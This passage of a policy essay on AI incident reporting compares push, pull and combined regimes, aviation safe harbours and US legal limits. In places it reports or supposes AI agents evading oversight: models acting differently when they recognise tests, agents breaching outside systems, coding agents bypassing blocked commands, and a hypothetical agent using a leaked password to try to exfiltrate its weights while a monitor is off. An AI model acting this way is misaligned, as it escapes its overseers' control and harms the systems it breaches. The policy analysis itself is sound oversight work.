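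A more useful report would give the result of each important test twice, once for runs in which the model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested and once for the rest. If the two results were far apart, readers would know not to rely on the average. The comparison is imperfect, because a model may recognise a test without showing any sign the developer can detect.

Evidence from ordinary use avoids some of this problem, because an agent doing real work inside the company is less likely to classify its task as a test, though it still may. As test results become less reliable, a regulator should give more weight to records of what agents did during real work, including the near misses that current laws mostly leave out.

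## Combining standing reports with powers to ask

Records of what agents did during real work stay on a developer's servers, and an official needs some reason to ask for a particular record. A short standing report can supply one. The power to ask also improves the report, because a company has more reason to write truthfully if it expects officials to request the evidence behind its claims.

The EU already has a rough version of this combination. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It also describes two cases in which the developer was slow to disclose an incident and officials couldn't ask about it because they hadn't heard of it. When OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's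 public health insurer, it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

### The parts of a combined system

LawAI wants observable events to trigger reports, whether or not anyone is harmed. It proposes that California require developers to report whenever a model gets around its developer's controls, carries out a cyberattack on its own, or disrupts critical infrastructure, and whenever someone copies or alters an unreleased model's weights without permission. The Office of Emergency Services could add categories by regulation rather than legislation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) instead defines incidents as events that caused harm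 or could have. This definition covers more, but someone has to judge whether an event could have caused harm.

LawAI's triggers might cover too many incidents. A coding agent that gets around a blocked command has bypassed a control, and this may happen many times a day. A regulator could let developers count contained cases like that in a quarterly report and require immediate notice only when an agent reaches a system it was not supposed to.

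LawAI would also require developers to report near misses and anything else that, in their own opinion, bears materially on public safety. A developer cannot complain that this rule is unclear, because the test is what it believed. But officials would struggle to prove what a developer believed without reading its internal messages, so they would need the power to demand them.

Aviation shows that failing to share news of a near miss can be deadly. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ridge on the same approach. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

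Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with one another, though the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how they use the agreement. LawAI proposes letting the state send confidential alerts to other developers exposed to the same weakness. GovAI also recommends that developers make plans to fix each failure and that someone later check whether they carried out those plans.

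Regulators' questions are of little use once the evidence is gone. LawAI wants developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years, and GovAI wants the law to specify what data they must keep. The two ideas work better together, because a duty to keep evidence of an incident begins only when someone recognises the incident. OpenAI's staff saw odd behaviour in May without recognising what it would lead to. Requiring developers to keep the logs of all agents for a shorter period, perhaps a year, would cover the months before anyone recognised the incident. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, which would have helped Hugging Face in July.

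LawAI would let the Office of Emergency Services follow up by compelling records and testimony, examining the systems involved with the help of outside experts, and publishing what it finds. The office could also direct a developer to investigate specified questions. This last power is important because a subpoena for documents produces only what a company already has. A company that decided not to look would have little to hand over, and an order to investigate removes that advantage.

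Someone also has to check the answers. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom approved SB 813, which creates a system for certifying independent verification organisations, outside bodies with enough technical skill to review AI models for safety risks and recommend remedies (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A second law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. *Executive Order N-9-26* gives California until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria that verification organisations must meet.

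### Where the proposals of autumn 2026 conflict

The same order asked officials to study stronger measures, including verifiers who would work on site at every large developer. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November, eight days after the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how to carry out laws like SB 53.

| Proposal | What developers would report | How outsiders would check | Most distinctive idea |
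|---|---|---|---|
| LawAI | Observable incidents, near misses and quarterly risk reports, with updates within 24 hours | State power to compel records and testimony | Orders to investigate specified questions |
| GovAI | Near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Independent investigation of serious cases | A pilot safe harbour |
| Carnegie | Sufficient information on serious incidents | A stronger network of evaluators and assessors | Using SB 53 to gather evidence for later rules |
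| California's recommendations | More kinds of incident, and automated AI research | Mandatory independent testing at every stage | Emergency shutdown orders |

The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* and California disagree about who should decide what safe practice is. The report defends letting companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify their claims. AI changes quickly, so rules written too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed. The recommendations described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) propose that "the state, not companies themselves" set baseline standards.

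Carnegie's account of "trust but verify" describes a sound approach but overstates what SB 53 provides, because the law gives the office that receives the reports no power to demand a follow-up. The state's position requires officials to write standards for dangers that there are no agreed methods of measuring yet. Officials could first impose duties that don't depend on such methods, like running monitors on every evaluation that involves hacking, and add limits on risk later.

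A less visible conflict concerns the quarterly summaries of internal risk. The executive order asked whether verifiers should check the risk assessments that companies file. LawAI would replace the summaries, because a developer can assess less and so limit what the state learns. If LawAI is right, checking the present summaries would achieve little, since a verifier could confirm that a summary was accurate even if the assessment behind it covered very little. The state should therefore fix the content of the reports before it puts much effort into verifying them.

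LawAI's quarterly reports would cover each category of catastrophic risk, plus the risks of automating AI research. They would include any finding that a model had reached, or would probably reach, a dangerous capability. Similarly, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in October that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). California's recommendations also call for transparency about this use.

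The weakest part of LawAI's plan is the trigger for its 24-hour updates. A developer would have to send one when a risk "substantially exceeds" the level it last reported, which requires the kind of judgement that LawAI criticises in SB 53's definition of incidents. A change of tier in the developer's own framework would be easier to recognise, if the developer had published a tier.

The proposals also differ over who investigates. LawAI would use a state office and GovAI would use independent investigators, while California's recommendations rely heavily on verification organisations. A verifier working inside a lab would notice things missing from the reports, but would also depend every day on the goodwill of the people it was checking. A private verifier that hopes for more work from a developer probably has more reason to be lenient than King County's restaurant inspectors did, so the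 state needs its own power to ask for information even if it certifies good verifiers.

California Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A competing bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, covers transparency, independent evaluation and reporting, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks for harmonised rules. One national system would spare companies from reporting the same incident to several offices on different forms, but a weak federal law that overrode the states would leave officials with less than they have now.

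### Aviation's safe harbour

After the 1974 crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their mistakes. It soon concluded that people would speak more freely to an organisation that could not punish them, and in 1976 the space agency NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System on its behalf. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports, and NASA's analysts may call them back with questions. The analysts then remove anything that would identify those involved, and publish warnings and a searchable database.

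The protection has two parts. First, the FAA may not use a report sent to NASA as evidence in an enforcement case unless it concerns an accident or a crime. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names attached. Second, if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they sent NASA a report within ten days, did not break the rules deliberately or show a lack of competence, and had committed no other violation in the past five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

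The number of reports grew from roughly 400 a month in the early years to tens of thousands a year by the end of the 1990s. This is weak evidence that the safe harbour encouraged reporting, because air traffic also grew and reports became easier to send.

Denmark offers a better comparison. In 2001 it required aviation staff to report, made failure to do so an offence, and promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. The country's air traffic control service received 980 reports in the following year, up from 15 the year before. Part of the increase came from the new law covering more kinds of event, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 65-fold rise. GovAI and LawAI suggest a similar combination of standing duty and safe harbour for AI.

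Frontier developers are companies with lawyers, so the FAA's separate programme for companies is a closer model than reporting by individual pilots, who fear losing their licences. An airline that discovers a violation can usually avoid a fine if it tells the FAA before the agency finds out, stops the violation at once and agrees on a lasting fix.

That programme has also gone wrong. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It then flew them on 1,451 more flights, and an FAA supervisor who was too friendly with the airline accepted the disclosure. A year later, after whistleblowers had complained, the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. The programme required companies to stop the dangerous activity first, which Southwest did not do. A safe harbour for AI would need the same condition,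 and an official with no interest in overlooking a breach of it.

The White House is moving towards a looser arrangement. On 12 November its AI task force urged federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report more (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). A month earlier the same task force had warned developers of unspecified consequences if they did not report. Three weeks later the Justice Department said that it would investigate and prosecute misconduct involving AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). Given all three statements, a lawyer could not safely advise a company to disclose its own wrongdoing.

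Relief also has to depend on reporting. If agencies were lenient with every company for a year, a company that stayed silent would gain as much as one that reported honestly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* avoids this by pairing its safe harbour with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

A federal agency's promise also cannot bind California's attorney general, who used OpenAI's own count of its incidents against it in court. In EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, Alan Butler, the privacy group's director, opposes a Senate bill on telecommunications security that would limit both companies' liability and states' power to enforce the law, arguing that it could make a bad problem much worse. His objection is persuasive against broad immunity but less so against a rule that protects only the report and leaves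 a state free to sue over the harm using evidence it obtains elsewhere.

Aviation already has a rule like this for accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, can demand evidence, but a person suing for damages may not use the board's report in court. California could apply the same rule to the findings that LawAI wants the Office of Emergency Services to publish. Otherwise, companies will probably have their litigation lawyers review every answer they give to safety investigators.

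### Secrets, staff and small companies

Most objections to reporting depend on who receives the report. Another developer whose software has the same flaw may urgently need details of an escape that are too dangerous to publish. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, says more generally that actionable information should reach "the right sets of actors" in time.

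| Recipient | What it needs | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Government safety office | Short notices, quarterly reports and answers to questions | Working attack code and model weights |
| Independent verifier, on the company's premises | Logs, test results and access to models | Nothing relevant, but copies stay with the company |
| Other developers | The flaw and how to fix it | The company's name, research plans and customers |
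| The public | Numbers of incidents, tiers, verifiers' conclusions and causes once repaired | Details that would help an attacker |

The California Legislature's *SB 53* already exempts incident reports and internal-risk reports from the state's public records law, but confidentiality does not prevent theft. An office that held records of every developer's unrepaired weaknesses would attract spies, and state agencies do get hacked. The best protection is to collect less. In its first notice, a developer can report that an agent escaped through a package server but leave out how it did so, and an official who needs the details can inspect them at the company.

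In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government may owe compensation if it publishes them after promising secrecy. A company that hands over data knowing that the law allows publication has a much weaker claim, so a reporting law should spell out in advance what officials may share.

Some companies may worry more about who receives their reports than about leaks. In March 2026 the Defense Department removed Anthropic from its supply chain after a dispute over how it could use the company's models. According to LawAI, one federal judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, while an appeals court upheld a related exclusion. A developer in that position would hesitate to report an embarrassing near miss to a Pentagon official. Yet the White House task force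 has put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing the federal process for flagging incidents, according to Hoefer. NASA's role in aviation suggests that reports should go to an office with technical skill and no power to punish or to award contracts.

Reporting need not burden small developers much, since a first notice could fit on one page and only large developers would owe quarterly reports. California's recommendations would extend baseline standards to all AI companies, which could cost a start-up far more than reporting would. However, exempting everyone below the frontier would leave a gap. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that freely available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No frontier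 developer would have seen that worm or had a duty to report it.

Reports from victims and bystanders could fill some of this gap without burdening small developers. Outside researchers, for example, found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from citizens.

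Weak staffing is a better objection, but a combined system needs fewer people than one might expect. Suppose five developers each send 80 notices a year and an official spends two hours on each. That takes 800 hours, about half of one person's working year. If one notice in ten deserves a follow-up lasting three working weeks, the 40 follow-ups take 120 weeks, or between two and three people's time. The difficulty is hiring people who can tell which notices deserve a follow-up. California has made a start, as someone who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* now works at its Office of Emergency Services. Another co-writer has gone to Anthropic and one of the report's advisers to OpenAI, and both companies can presumably pay more than the state.

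### Can an American government compel these reports?

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak, and companies have used it to challenge disclosure laws with some success, particularly in California.

The rule most favourable to governments comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. A state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply this test to a California law that made pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded abortions.

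Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court for the western states involved reports more like those on AI safety. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a law that made social media companies report to the attorney general twice a year on how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies take positions on controversial subjects. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a law that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and give the assessment to the attorney general on request. The court held that this requirement was also probably unconstitutional because it made companies give opinions about harm.

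In the second case, the court applied the First Amendment even though the assessments were confidential and officials received them only on request. Reporting to a confidential recipient, or waiting to be asked, may therefore not avoid the problem.

Both cases involved laws that pressed companies to judge other people's speech, while an AI safety report might describe conduct, such as an agent breaking into a server. Courts have also long accepted detailed reporting to securities, tax and workplace safety regulators. Even so, some reporting duties carry more legal risk than others. LawAI's observable triggers require companies to report facts and should be fairly safe. A duty to state how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe requires an opinion on a disputed subject, and a court might treat it like the assessments in *NetChoice*. A state could reduce the risk by requiring test results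 and monitoring records and having its own experts form the opinion.

In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over a related California law, AB 2013, which makes developers publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued, finding xAI's claims about its secrets too general. The ruling is preliminary and concerns training data, but it suggests that a developer challenging a reporting law will have to show exactly which trade secrets a report would reveal.

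### One near miss under three regimes

Suppose that on 3 March an AI agent doing research at a company finds a password in an old log and uses it to try to send the model's weights to an outside server. A firewall blocks the transfer, and an engineer notices an hour later. Nobody outside the company is harmed. A thorough investigation would show that agents had been able to read the password since January and had used it twice before, and that the monitor for this kind of work was switched off. The company deletes ordinary logs after 90 days.

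Under the push-only regime, the company must send a short notice within 24 hours and a report every quarter, but officials cannot ask for more. Under the pull-only regime, officials may ask for anything, but the company has no duty to report or keep records. Under the combined regime, the company must send the notice and the quarterly report and preserve evidence, and officials may ask for information. The combined regime also includes outside verification and confidential alerts.

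| What the authority knows | Push only | Pull only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a day | An agent tried to send out the weights and a firewall stopped it | Nothing | The same as under push only, and the company must now keep its logs |
| After a month | Whatever the company has chosen to add | Nothing, unless someone has tipped it off | How long the password was exposed, the two earlier uses and the missing monitor |
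| After a year | The company reports that it has fixed the problem | That one attempt occurred, if it sent every developer a general question | A verifier repeated the attempt and it failed, and two other developers found the same weakness after an alert |

The push-only authority makes the best use of its powers on the first day, but learns almost nothing after that. It cannot tell whether the company fixed the cause or just changed the password. The pull-only authority might send every developer a questionnaire in November and get an honest answer, but by then the company has deleted the logs, so nobody can discover the two earlier uses.

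The combined regime depends on the engineer noticing the blocked transfer. If nobody notices it, none of the three authorities will know about it after a day, and only a quarterly question about unmonitored work might lead the combined regime's authority to the gap. A dishonest company could also call the event a network fault under any of the three regimes, but it would take a bigger risk under the combined one, because an official could ask for the firewall's records and the engineer could contradict the company under oath.

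How the authority uses the company's answers affects the next report. The company found the two earlier uses only because officials told it to look. If the authority fined the company for them, the next engineer to see a blocked transfer would probably have to call a lawyer before anyone sent a notice.
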